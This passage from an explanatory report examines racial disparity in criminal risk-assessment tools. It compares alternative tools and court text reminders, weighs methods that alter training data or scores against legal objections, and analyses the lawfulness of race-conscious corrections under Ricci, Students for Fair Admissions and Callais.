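Every alternative had smaller gaps than COMPAS. This is good evidence that COMPAS's other questions widened the disparity in Broward without making its predictions more accurate. As expected from the impossibility results, none of the alternatives closed the gap between people with the same outcome.

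The comparison favoured the alternatives somewhat, because Coston and colleagues trained them on half of the Broward records, while COMPAS was developed years earlier. The data also left out people who stayed in jail. Gillis and colleagues raise the practical objection that the method produces a set of models and picks one at random for each prediction, so the same person could get different results on different days. A court could hardly defend that, but it could look for a single model with a similar gap.

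**Dropping or capping arrest-based inputs.** Criminal history accounted for 66 per cent of the racial difference in PCRA scores in Skeem and Lowenkamp's 2016 study. If removing it reduced the difference from 0.34 to about 0.12 standard deviations, a cut-off with 60 per cent of white people below it would have an impact ratio of about 0.92 instead of 0.78. This is a rough estimate, because removing the inputs would also change the spread of the scores. It would probably also make the tool less accurate, since a long record predicts further arrests. A cap is a compromise. If the tool counts no more than two prior arrests, someone arrested 12 times for drug possession scores no higher on that item than someone arrested twice. The county should test both versions in its search before choosing.

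**Predicting violent crime only.** COMPAS's separate violence scale allows a direct comparison. The figures below come from ProPublica's published files, without Barenstein's correction, and count both medium and high scores as above low-risk.

| | General scale | Violence scale |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated low-risk | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| White defendants rated low-risk | 65.2% | 79.8% |
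| **Impact ratio** | **0.63** | **0.73** |
| Impact ratio of a perfect predictor | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Black defendants above low-risk who had the outcome | 63% | 21% |
| White defendants above low-risk who had the outcome | 59% | 17% |

The violence scale still fails the four-fifths rule, but by less. A perfect predictor of violence would pass easily, so base rates explain much less of the remaining gap. However, about four in five people the scale rated above low-risk had no new violent arrest within two years, which is a drawback if a county uses it for detention.

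In *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020) tested how much accuracy a tool loses when its designers reduce the racial difference in its scores. They predicted arrests for violent crime in a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. Their algorithms either left race out, tried to remove its indirect influence, or used it explicitly. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.71 to 0.72, but the correlation between race and score ranged from zero to 0.21.

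With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.21 means the average scores are about 0.43 standard deviations apart. If 60 per cent of white people were rated low-risk, about 43 per cent of Black people would be, giving an impact ratio of 0.72. With no correlation, the ratio would be close to 1. A large reduction in disparity therefore came with almost no loss of overall accuracy, though it changed the balance between equal predictive values and equal false positive rates. The algorithms that used race openly could achieve the best calibration and the most even error rates, but whether a court may use race this way is a separate question.

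**Moving the cut-off.** Counting medium scores as favourable in Broward County raised the ratio relative to Hispanic defendants from 0.59 to 0.81 and narrowed the gap in favourable rates from 30 to 17 percentage points. A county could make this change in its release conditions matrix within a day, without a new model. However, it would release more people who are later arrested again, so it should estimate that number first.

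### Text reminders instead of detention

An alternative does not have to be another risk tool. If a county detains people because they might miss a hearing, it could help them attend instead. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested this kind of help in New York City with people who had received a summons for a low-level offence (*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, 2020).

Fishbane and colleagues first redesigned the summons form so that the court date and the consequences of missing it were easier to find. Police adopted the new form in stages from 2016, and the share of people who missed court fell from about 47 to 41 per cent, according to Big Think, a relative drop of 13 per cent. The second study covered more than 23,000 people who had given police a mobile number. They were randomly assigned to receive no texts or one of three sets of messages, sent seven, three and one days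 before the hearing. The texts reduced missed hearings by 21 per cent on average, and by up to 26 per cent according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. The researchers estimated that the two measures together led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

The results suggest that many people who miss court have forgotten or misunderstood the date. In related laboratory experiments, criminal justice professionals tended to see missed hearings as unintentional, while members of the public saw them as more deliberate and were therefore less willing to support reminders.

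In the invented county from the validation example, 1,500 of 10,000 released defendants missed a hearing. If text reminders worked as well there as in New York, sending them to everyone would prevent about 315 missed hearings. Jailing the 2,000 people rated high-risk would prevent 600, but the other 1,400 would have attended anyway. A county could argue that reminders are therefore not "equally effective", but even the Office of Legal Counsel's standard takes account of cost, and texts are far cheaper than 2,000 jail places. Racial gaps in the failure-to-appear score would also do much less harm if a high score led to an extra text instead of jail.

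The New York results may not carry over fully to bail hearings. Only about 11 per cent of people gave a phone number, and they may have been more willing to attend than the rest. People facing felony charges also have stronger reasons to stay away than people with a summons for a minor offence. A county could test this by randomly assigning reminders to released defendants for a few months. It would still need other measures for the 100 defendants in the example who fled to avoid prosecution, and for anyone a judge considers dangerous.

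## Altering training data and the objection that it changes the case

The alternatives considered so far, such as dropping a question, moving a cut-off or sending reminders, do not change the vendor's training file, which shows what police and courts recorded. Pre-processing does change it. Its advocates expect that if the training records contain no racial disparity, the tool's scores will contain little or none. Critics answer that the tool would then score real people on events that never happened. How far the critics are right depends on what the method alters and whose records it alters.

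### Changing or reweighting past outcomes

The simplest method changes labels in the training data. Kamiran and Calders (2011) call it "massaging" in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Suppose a training file holds 40 Black and 60 white defendants, and 20 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white ones had no new arrest. The favourable label, no new arrest, then applies to 50 per cent of the Black defendants and 67 per cent of the white ones.

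1. Train a preliminary model that estimates each person's chance of having no new arrest.
2. List the Black defendants who were rearrested, starting with those the model rated most likely to avoid arrest.
3. List the white defendants with no new arrest, starting with those the model rated least likely to avoid one.
4. Flip the labels of the same number of people at the top of each list.
5. Train the final tool on the changed file.

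The number of flips in each group is the gap in favourable rates, multiplied by the product of the group sizes and divided by their sum:

$$M = \left(\frac{40}{60}-\frac{20}{40}\right)\times\frac{40\times 60}{40+60} = 4$$

After four flips in each group, 24 of the 40 Black defendants and 36 of the 60 white defendants have the favourable label. That is 60 per cent of each group, and the total number of favourable labels stays at 60. Kamiran and Calders start with borderline cases because flipping them reduces accuracy least. In Barenstein's corrected Broward file, the formula gives 161 flips in each group, which together change about 6 per cent of the 5,271 records.

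Kamiran and Calders thought massaging "rather intrusive" and offered reweighting as an alternative that changes no label. Each record's weight is the share of the file that its combination of race and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Black defendants with no new arrest make up 20 per cent of this file, but would make up 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent if race and outcome were unrelated, so each of their records gets a weight of 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2.

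| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Black, new arrest | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| White, no new arrest | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| White, new arrest | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |

The weighted rates are again 60 per cent for both groups. For software that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and delete others until the counts match the last column. In all their experiments, they altered only the training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. The finished tool does not need a new defendant's race as an input.

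### Changing the facts about each person

Feldman and colleagues change the inputs and leave the labels as they are. They rank each person within their own group, then replace the person's value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution. Suppose a Black defendant with five prior arrests and a white defendant with three both rank at the 80th percentile of their groups. With two groups, the common value is the midpoint, so the tool counts four arrests for both. Everyone keeps their place within their own group, but the number of arrests no longer reveals race.

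The vendor can also repair the data partially. A half repair would give these two defendants 4.5 and 3.5 arrests. The loss of accuracy from repair varies widely. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy separately for people with each outcome and averaged the results. A full repair by sex on income data lowered this average from about 74 to 72 per cent, but a full repair by age on German credit data lowered it from about 72 to 50 per cent, the level expected from random guessing. Neither experiment used court records.

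Calmon, Wei and colleagues change inputs and labels together in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017). Their software looks for the random transformation that keeps the dataset as a whole as close as possible to the original, subject to two limits. The rates of favourable and unfavourable outcomes may differ between groups only by a set proportion, and each kind of record may be changed, on average, only by a set amount. Without the second limit, the software could achieve perfect equality by replacing every record with one drawn at random from the whole population.

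The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 records from ProPublica's Broward data. The penalty was one point for moving someone to the next age band or the next band of prior offences, and two points for relabelling a reoffender as a non-reoffender. Larger jumps between bands, and relabelling a non-reoffender as a reoffender, carried a penalty of 10,000 points, which in effect ruled them out. The table shows the share of each group labelled as reoffending.

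| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The software raised the impact ratio of the labels, comparing Black men with white women, from 0.64 to 0.94 by erasing almost a third of the reoffences recorded for Black men. Its next most common change for young Black men was to move them from the under-25 band to the 25–45 band. The starting rates are probably too high, because they come from ProPublica's file, which contained an error that Barenstein did not find until two years later.

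The method also randomly alters new defendants' records before the tool scores them, with probabilities that depend on race and sex.

*An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) extends the ranking method to counts and to combinations of inputs. Adjusting each input separately can leave race detectable from a combination, such as youth and a long record. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the inputs one after another, ranking each person's prior offences among people of the same race and similar adjusted age, and so on through the juvenile record.

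Many people share the same value when a variable is a count, and Johndrow and Lum break these ties at random. Suppose there are equal numbers of white and Black defendants, half of the white defendants and 30 per cent of the Black defendants have no prior arrests, and another 20 per cent of each group have exactly one. Overall, 40 per cent of defendants have none. A white defendant with no arrests gets a random rank in the bottom half of the white group. One time in five, that rank falls above 40 per cent, and the adjusted record shows an arrest. A Black defendant with one arrest has an even chance of having none in the adjusted record. To limit the effect of luck, Johndrow and Lum average the predictions from 50 adjusted versions of the data, so about ten of the 50 would show an arrest that this white defendant never had.

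On the Broward data, the method made the distribution of predicted risk nearly identical across races. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, still slightly above the 0.70 that Northpointe reported for COMPAS. Other measures moved in different directions.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, original inputs | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, adjusted inputs | 18% | 22% | 19% |
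| Positive predictive value, original inputs | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value, adjusted inputs | 75% | 63% | 65% |

False positive rates became more equal, mainly because they rose for white and Hispanic defendants. Predictive values moved further apart, as expected from Chouldechova's identity.

Someone also has to choose the common distribution. Feldman and colleagues use one midway between the groups' distributions, whereas Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, use white defendants as the baseline. Using data on 300,000 people at arraignment in a large American city, they transformed Black defendants' records to resemble those of white defendants and then forecast arrests for violent crime. In the earlier example, the Black defendant's five arrests would count as three, and the white defendant's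 three would not change. Berk and colleagues argue that this makes Black defendants better off as a class and white defendants no worse off. The comparison leaves out future victims, who would be harmed if the lower forecasts turned out to be wrong.

The last method adds invented people to the training data. SMOTE, a common technique for enlarging a small group, creates a new case somewhere between two similar real ones. Given a 22-year-old with two prior arrests and a 26-year-old with four, it might create a 24-year-old with three.

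| Method | What changes in the training file | Does a new defendant's record change? |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels | Outcomes | No |
| Reweighting | The influence of each record | No |
| Ranking within groups (Feldman and colleagues) | Inputs | Yes |
| Optimisation (Calmon and colleagues) | Inputs and outcomes | Yes, at random |
| Chained adjustment (Johndrow and Lum) | Inputs | Yes, partly at random |
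| White baseline (Berk and colleagues) | Black defendants' inputs | Yes, if Black |
| Synthetic cases | New people appear | No |

### Boswell and Prakash's objection

In *On the Fairness of Fake Data in Legal AI* (2020), Boswell, of the University of Sydney's law school, and Prakash, of its school of computer science, argue that courts should not use tools trained in these ways. They admit finding little case law to build on, because the idea of someone outside the courts changing the facts or results of cases is so strange that lawyers have had no reason to develop a theory about it.

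The objection begins with the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. Its example is a defendant called Plato, who does not belong to a protected group. The past cases most like his all ended favourably. A vendor then massages the data by changing those outcomes to unfavourable, so the tool classifies Plato unfavourably too. He loses the result that the real cases would have given him, even though the method was meant to make the tool fairer.

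In a common-law system, only an appeal or a similar procedure can change a court's decision. If a programmer changes decisions to satisfy a statistical formula, people cannot know what the law requires of them or what case they have to meet. Boswell and Prakash regard this as a breach of the rule of law. They also expect each altered record to shift the tool's output a little. Judges would come to rely on that output, and precedent would gradually change without any court having decided to change it.

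Altering the data also introduces invented facts. In a second version of the example, Plato belongs to a protected group and his case depends on his previous convictions. After optimisation, the tool compares him with people whose convictions the software has randomly altered. Those people's facts "never existed outside of the algorithm", yet they help determine what happens to him. With SMOTE, both the facts and the outcomes of the comparison cases can be artificial. Boswell and Prakash add that Calmon and colleagues give no guidance on setting the distortion limit, so a programmer could choose it without legal oversight.

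The experiment itself supports this last complaint well. Calmon and colleagues wrote that they chose the penalties by their own judgement, for demonstration. With the distortion limit at 0.25, they found no solution once the permitted gap between groups fell to about 20 per cent, but with the limit at 0.5 they could lower the gap to 10 per cent. The limit therefore determines how much equality a county can achieve and how many records it must change to do so, and neither is a technical question.

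Boswell and Prakash do not reject fair algorithms altogether. They prefer in-processing and post-processing, which leave the data unchanged. They would also confine automated decisions to matters such as licences, visas and small civil claims, under legislation passed for the purpose.

### When only past labels change

The objection is weakest when the vendor of a tool like the PSA or COMPAS has changed only the training labels. A precedent is a court's ruling on a point of law, which other courts follow because of its reasoning and the court's rank. The labels record events, such as a rearrest in 2014, that no lawyer could cite to a judge as authority. The people whose labels the vendor flips also lose nothing, because their court files, sentences and criminal records stay the same and there is no decision for anyone to appeal.

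The argument about like cases also needs narrowing. After the training data is altered, the finished tool still treats present defendants with identical records alike, but its estimates no longer reflect the real outcomes of similar people. Suppose eight of 20 past white defendants with exactly Plato's record were rearrested, so his estimated risk is 40 per cent. If the vendor relabels four of the other 12 as rearrested, the estimate rises to 60 per cent and may cross a cut-off. Because the finished tool does not use race, a Black defendant with the same record would also get 60 per cent.

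That still harms Plato. He may go to jail because of four arrests that never happened, and his lawyer could not find out. The altered file also gives false statistics. Massaging the corrected Broward data would make it appear that about 38 per cent of each group had been rearrested, although the recorded rates are 43 per cent for Black defendants and 30 per cent for white defendants. A vendor who calculated outcome rates from the altered file and printed them beside each score would mislead the judge about both groups.

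Reweighting gives some true records more influence than others. It avoids the invented arrests but has a similar effect on the estimates. The method is common in statistics, for instance when a pollster has interviewed too few young people, but the pollster knows the real number of young people from a census. A vendor who reweights arrests until the races match is assuming that the true rates are equal.

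### When the defendant's own record changes

The objection is strongest when software alters the record of the person in court. If a white defendant with three prior arrests is scored as having four, the score rests on a false statement about that defendant. A defence lawyer who compared the score sheet with the police record would find the error and ask the court to correct it. Courts recognise a defendant's right to accurate information at sentencing, and a vendor probably could not justify the error by saying it was deliberate.

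These methods are open to the complaint that they treat like cases differently. Under Feldman and colleagues' method, a Black defendant and a white defendant who each have five prior arrests will usually get different scores, because five arrests is a different rank in each group. Calmon and colleagues' random transformation can give different results to two people of the same race and sex with identical records, or to the same person on two runs.

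The complaint about decided cases is also more serious here than for labels. Many risk tools count prior convictions, and each conviction is a court's judgment. Software that counts five convictions as four leaves one of those judgments out of the score, and counting three as four adds a judgment that no court gave.

A vendor could defend the adjusted number as a measure of rank. The white defendant with three arrests does have more arrests than 80 per cent of white defendants, and COMPAS already ranks women against women and men against men. If the score sheet gave the real number of arrests and described the adjusted figure as a rank within the defendant's race, nothing on it would be false. But the county would then be openly scoring people by race, which replaces the accuracy problem with the equal-protection problem.

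### When the labels are judges' decisions

Boswell and Prakash write mainly about systems that learn from the outcomes of legal cases. If a vendor trained a tool to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, flipping a label would mean recording a release where a judge had ordered detention. The complaint about changing decisions without an appeal would then be literally true of the training data.

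Even so, most bail orders bind only the parties, and the original order would remain in force. The danger is that the tool would misdescribe what courts do. If it reported that courts release 60 per cent of similar defendants when the real figure was 50 per cent, a judge would reasonably take the higher figure as a fact about other judges, and the tool would be changing judicial practice while appearing to describe it. A system trained on altered appeal rulings would be worse, because the altered outcomes would be precedents.

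The case for correcting labels is stronger when they come from people's decisions. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for board positions. A model trained on those records would copy the preference. A tool trained on New York judges' bail orders would likewise learn the disparity that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found there. But training the tool on missed hearings or arrests is a better remedy than flipping labels, because the county no longer needs to guess which orders were biased.

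### Whether the original records are accurate

Defenders of pre-processing reply that the unaltered file was already a biased record of who offends. Johndrow and Lum point to drug crime. Public health researchers estimate that Black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate, but police arrest Black users several times as often as white users. Since nobody can measure the bias in arrest records exactly, Johndrow and Lum would assume that the races reoffend at the same rate until there is adequate evidence otherwise.

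Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the same point to accuracy. If the arrest data are biased, some departures from them bring the tool closer to the truth, but critics of fairness corrections count every departure as an error. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also applied causal methods to the COMPAS data and found that common models such as logistic regression made the racial bias in the data worse. They conclude that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters.

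The first half of this argument is convincing, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves note that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Without reliable figures on offending, nobody can check whether a corrected tool predicts it better.

Showing that a file is biased also does not show that these corrections repair it. In the earlier hypothetical, 60 per cent of both groups in Broward reoffended, but police caught 71 per cent of the Black offenders and half of the white ones. About 43 per cent of the white defendants with no new arrest would be offenders whom police missed, so a vendor who flipped those defendants' labels at random would be right less than half the time. Flipping a Black defendant's label from "arrested" to "not arrested" would always be wrong, because everyone arrested in this example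 had offended. Massaging would correctly equalise the two groups' rates but add many false labels. If police had instead arrested many Black defendants who had done nothing wrong, those flips would often be right. Massaging selects borderline cases in both situations, whether or not their labels are wrong.

Some researchers try to model the error in the labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unbiased label exists behind each recorded one, and estimates weights that compensate for the bias without changing any label or input. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that when records wrongly deny the favourable label to some members of one group, reweighting can recover the most accurate tool under certain conditions. Requiring that people who deserve the favourable result receive it equally often in each group can do the same. Requiring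 equal rates of favourable results overall, or equal rates of both kinds of error, may fail. A county therefore needs some idea of how its records are biased before it picks a correction.

Defenders also reply that every tool already changes the facts of a case. The PSA's new-arrest score treats a 23-year-old and a 60-year-old as the same age and ignores juvenile records. Calmon and colleagues sorted prior offences into none, one to three, and more than three before they altered any data. A cap discards more of the record when it counts 12 arrests as two than a repair does when it counts five as four.

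This refutes the idea that a tool could use the raw facts of a case, but a cap still differs from a repair. A cap is a published rule about which facts matter, and it applies to everyone in the same way. A defendant can look it up, and a court can ask whether it is sensible. The repair depends on the defendant's race, and it can record an arrest that did not happen. Berk and colleagues observe that people disagree about what makes two defendants similar, for example over whether a juvenile record should count. The same disagreement affects newer methods such as *CausalPre* (2025), which aims to remove unfair influences from the data and keep valid ones, because someone has to decide which influences are unfair. Legislators and judges can argue openly about whether juvenile records should count, but not if the answer is hidden in a data transformation.

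### In-processing and post-processing

In-processing leaves the file alone and changes how the tool learns from it. Normally, training software looks for the formula with the smallest total error. Boswell and Prakash favour adding a penalty that grows as the predictions become more closely related to race:

$$\text{total error} + \eta \times \text{dependence of predictions on race}$$

A larger *η* weakens the link with race more but makes the software less accurate. The software will put less weight on inputs that differ between groups, such as prior arrests. They like this approach because the trade-off is explicit in the formula.

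In-processing differs less from pre-processing than it seems to. Training software adds up the errors on all the records, so giving a record a weight of two has the same effect as including it twice. A vendor can reweight the file before training, which is called pre-processing, or put the same weights into the error formula, which is called in-processing, and get the same tool. Neither *η* nor the distortion limit has an obviously correct value, so Boswell and Prakash's complaint about unsupervised programmers applies to both methods.

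They also recommend adversarial training, in which one network predicts the outcome from a shared layer of recoded inputs and another predicts race from the same layer. Training adjusts the shared layer to make the first network more accurate and the second less accurate. The original file stays intact, but the tool converts every new defendant's record into a version from which race is hard to predict. This resembles Johndrow and Lum's method, except that nobody can read the converted record.

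Post-processing adjusts the result after the tool has produced a score. In one method that Boswell and Prakash endorse, cases near the cut-off are decided in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. Suppose anyone with a risk score above 50 is rated high-risk, and the adjustment applies between 45 and 55. A Black defendant who scores 53 becomes low-risk, and a white defendant who scores 47 becomes high-risk. In another method, several models vote, and race decides the result whenever they disagree. The facts of each case stay the same, but two people with the same record and score get different results because of race. By the standard Boswell and Prakash apply to massaging, this is a clearer failure to treat like cases alike than massaging is.

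Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, proved that pre-processing and post-processing can have identical effects. If a tool has two possible results, and there is at least one record it always rates low-risk and one it always rates high-risk, then a pre-processing step can replace any post-processing step with the same accuracy and the same disparity. For example, replacing the white defendant's record with one that is always rated high-risk has the same effect as changing the defendant's 47 to a high-risk rating. Khodadadian and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, some pre-processing steps achieve lower error and less disparity than the most accurate post-processing step.

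Post-processing mostly moves the change to a later stage. Its advantage is that the change is visible. The criminal record is correct, the original score is available, and the adjustment is a separate step that a defendant can challenge and a court can strike out. When the training file is massaged instead, the correction is spread across every weight in the model. Boswell and Prakash are right to value this transparency, but it is a stronger argument for disclosure than for one family of methods over another.

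Their proposal for human review does more to protect the individual. A person would first choose whether to let the algorithm decide. A favourable decision would stand, but an unfavourable one would be mixed in with the cases of people who had refused the algorithm, and a human would decide it without knowing the algorithm already had. In a bail court, judges would never see a high-risk score, so the tool could only help defendants. Many prosecutors would object. The proposal also does nothing about people whom the tool wrongly rates low-risk, but it would prevent an altered record from counting against anyone in court.

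### What an auditor should require

A county should first ask whether it needs to alter any data. Coston and colleagues built simple models that had smaller racial gaps than COMPAS without altering any records. Dropping or capping an input is easier to explain to a judge than changing its value.

A vendor that alters training data should keep the original file and a log of every change. For each altered record, the log should give the old and new values, the method, its settings and who approved them. Vendors might not do this unless a contract requires it. The documentation for AIF360, IBM's free fairness toolkit, describes a version of Calmon and colleagues' method that returns a new data set and is set by default to change labels. A vendor that saved only the new file could not show which outcomes were real. Synthetic cases need a permanent mark so that nobody later counts them as real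 defendants.

The auditor should also have the vendor train the tool twice, once on the original file and once on the altered file, and score the same people with both versions. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk under the original version | 420 | 600 |
| Moved from low-risk to a higher category | 8 | 45 |
| Moved from a higher category to low-risk | 60 | 10 |
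| Low-risk under the altered version | 472 | 565 |

Altering the training records raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.84, so the tool now passes the four-fifths rule. It also gives 53 people a worse rating, which the ratio does not show. The county should know that number before it adopts the tool, and the defence lawyer for each of those people should receive the scores with and without the alterations. Calibration tests and any outcome rates shown to judges should use the original records.

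Changes to a defendant's own inputs should meet stricter conditions. The score sheet should list the true facts, and the auditor should check a sample of sheets against court files. If a method needs to change those facts, the vendor should disclose the change as an adjustment to the score and state whether it depends on race. If the method makes random changes, an auditor can test it by scoring the same people 100 times. A county should not use the method for detention decisions if anyone's risk category changes between runs.

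## Whether the correction is itself lawful

A county that alters its training data to raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.84, as in the example above, may give 45 white defendants a worse rating as a result. One of them could sue for racial discrimination under equal protection. The Supreme Court applies the same rules to racial distinctions whichever group they favour, even when the aim is to reduce discrimination. A defendant of any race might also object under due process that the score rested on false facts.

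### *Ricci* and the strong basis in evidence

New Haven's 2003 fire department exams failed the four-fifths rule badly. The pass rates for captain were 64 per cent for white candidates and 38 per cent for both Black and Hispanic candidates. For lieutenant, they were 58 per cent for white candidates, 32 per cent for Black candidates and 20 per cent for Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios ran from 0.34 to 0.59. When the city discarded the results, 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

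The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in *Ricci* by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that an employer may not intentionally discriminate to avoid disparate-impact liability unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable. The pass rates alone did not provide that basis because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) explained, they supported only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The Court found no strong evidence that the city would have lost at the second or third step.

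An audit that stops at the impact ratio therefore does not legally justify a county's race-based correction. Validating the tool and searching for alternatives could produce the kind of evidence New Haven lacked. Even with that evidence, the defence fits a court tool poorly, because it depends on a threat of disparate-impact liability and no federal statute makes a county liable to defendants on that basis. A county in Illinois might cite the state's civil rights act as a source of that liability. But *Ricci* was a Title VII decision, and *The War Between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection*, a Cato Institute article, notes that the Court did not say whether meeting its test would satisfy the Equal Protection Clause.

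The 1991 Act also bars employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cut-offs by race, and the U.S. Supreme Court drew on that ban in its reasoning. Such adjustments are the crudest way to pass the disparate-impact test, so the ban matters to anyone who borrows the test from the Act.

Kennedy gave employers more freedom before a test is given, when they may consider how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". New Haven acted after the candidates had studied for the exam, taken it and received results. A county that revises its tool before scoring anyone is in a better position than New Haven was.

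### Strict scrutiny after *Students for Fair Admissions*

When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must prove that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to Faegre Drinker (2023), such programmes had to survive strict scrutiny, avoid using race as a stereotype or a negative, and eventually end, but neither university's programme met any of these requirements.

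The Court reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. Bail is not necessarily zero-sum, but if a county fixes the share of defendants rated low-risk, a correction that moves a Black defendant into that category must move someone else out. A correction that lowers some scores and raises none avoids this problem, although the county would still have to justify any racial classification.

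In the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for six justices that earlier cases had recognised only two compelling interests: preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. The Court added compliance with the Voting Rights Act, but only as it now reads the Act. The list does not include more accurate predictions or equal error rates.

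Louisiana had drawn a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge held that this probably violated the Voting Rights Act, so the state drew a second such district, stretching about 250 miles. The Supreme Court called the state's response understandable but struck down the new map because it concluded that the Act had never required the second district. A county that adopts different cut-offs by race because it fears a lawsuit would have a weaker excuse than Louisiana, which was responding to a judge's ruling.

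*Callais* also limits how a county can use biased arrest data to justify a racial adjustment. A government has no compelling interest in remedying the "effects of societal discrimination", so a general claim that police arrest too many Black people would not be enough. If a court had found that one police unit made unlawful racial stops from 2015 to 2018, the county could point to specific discrimination. But it could remedy that discrimination without using race, by deleting the unit's arrests from everyone's record. Narrow tailoring requires a government to consider race-neutral options, so having this one would count against a racial adjustment.

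Another part of *Callais* is more helpful to auditors. People who challenge an electoral map must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all the state's legitimate goals equally well. The Supreme Court said there is a strong inference of racial motive if a state's own criteria produce many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. Auditors can search for a less discriminatory risk tool in the same way, by generating candidates without using race, holding accuracy constant and comparing the results. *Callais* concerns voting, so it doesn't require a county to run such a search. But a county that found 50 equally accurate tools with smaller racial gaps and rejected them all for no stated reason would create evidence that could be used against it.

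### Four corrections in order of legal risk

| Correction | How it uses race | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Race-specific cut-offs | To decide which rating a score receives | Very high |
| Race-adjusted inputs | To change the facts that the tool scores | Very high, with a due-process problem as well |
| Race used only in training | To choose the weights, which then apply to everyone | Uncertain, and higher since 2023 |
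| Race-blind redesign chosen because it narrows a gap | To compare finished tools | Lowest of the four, but now before the Supreme Court |

If a county used race-specific cut-offs, they would be subject to strict scrutiny and probably would not survive it. Ranking defendants within their race, or converting Black defendants' records to a white baseline, makes the same racial distinction earlier in the calculation, so a county could not avoid strict scrutiny by calling either method a statistical adjustment.

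Flipping labels, reweighting records and penalising dependence on race during training are harder to classify, because the finished tool treats people with identical records alike, but its developers used race to decide how much each past case should count, intending to change the results.

A redesign such as dropping a question or capping the number of arrests the tool counts uses no racial data in the formula or its training. Race plays a part only because officials looked at the racial gap before choosing the redesign. Their legal risk falls further if they had another good reason for the change, for example that the question did not predict anything.

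### Arguments for race-aware design

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, distinguish two aims of discrimination law. Anti-classification means decision-makers should not sort people by race. Anti-subordination means the law should break down racial hierarchies, even if this sometimes requires unequal treatment. Supreme Court majorities have increasingly favoured anti-classification, while much of the scholarship on algorithms starts from anti-subordination or seeks a position between the two.

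Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie's *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) argues that leaving race out of a tool does not make it race-blind, because other inputs take over part of its predictive role. In a simple linear model, the weight on prior arrests becomes

$$b_{\text{race omitted}} = b + c\,\delta$$

Here *b* is the effect on risk of one more arrest among people of the same race, *c* is the difference in risk between Black and white defendants with the same number of arrests, and *δ* is the increase in the share of defendants who are Black with each additional arrest. If *b* is 4 percentage points, *c* is 10 points and *δ* is 0.1, the tool adds 5 points of risk per arrest, 1 of which stands in for race.

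Yang and Dobbie proposed two remedies. A developer can include race during training, keep the 4-point weight and then enter the same average value for every defendant's race. Or the developer can train the tool only on white defendants and apply the resulting weights to everyone. In their New York City data, both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

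This is the strongest argument for using race in training. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that governments may not do indirectly what they cannot do directly, and a county that uses an arrest weight inflated by race arguably does that. But if half the defendants in the example are Black, the average-race method understates Black defendants' recorded rearrest rate by 5 points and overstates white defendants' by 5. A white defendant jailed on that estimate could argue that the county had deliberately discarded accurate information to change the racial results.

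Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) goes further, arguing that not every use of race is disparate treatment and that a tool may use race to decide which other traits are informative. If frequent changes of address predicted missed hearings for white defendants but not for Black ones, the tool could count moves only for white defendants and become more accurate for both groups. Hellman compares this with a police description of a suspect, which may mention race without triggering strict scrutiny. The comparison is weak, because a witness describes one person, while the tool applies a rule to everyone of a given race. Two people of different races with the same record would get different scores, so this design belongs with race-adjusted inputs in the table.

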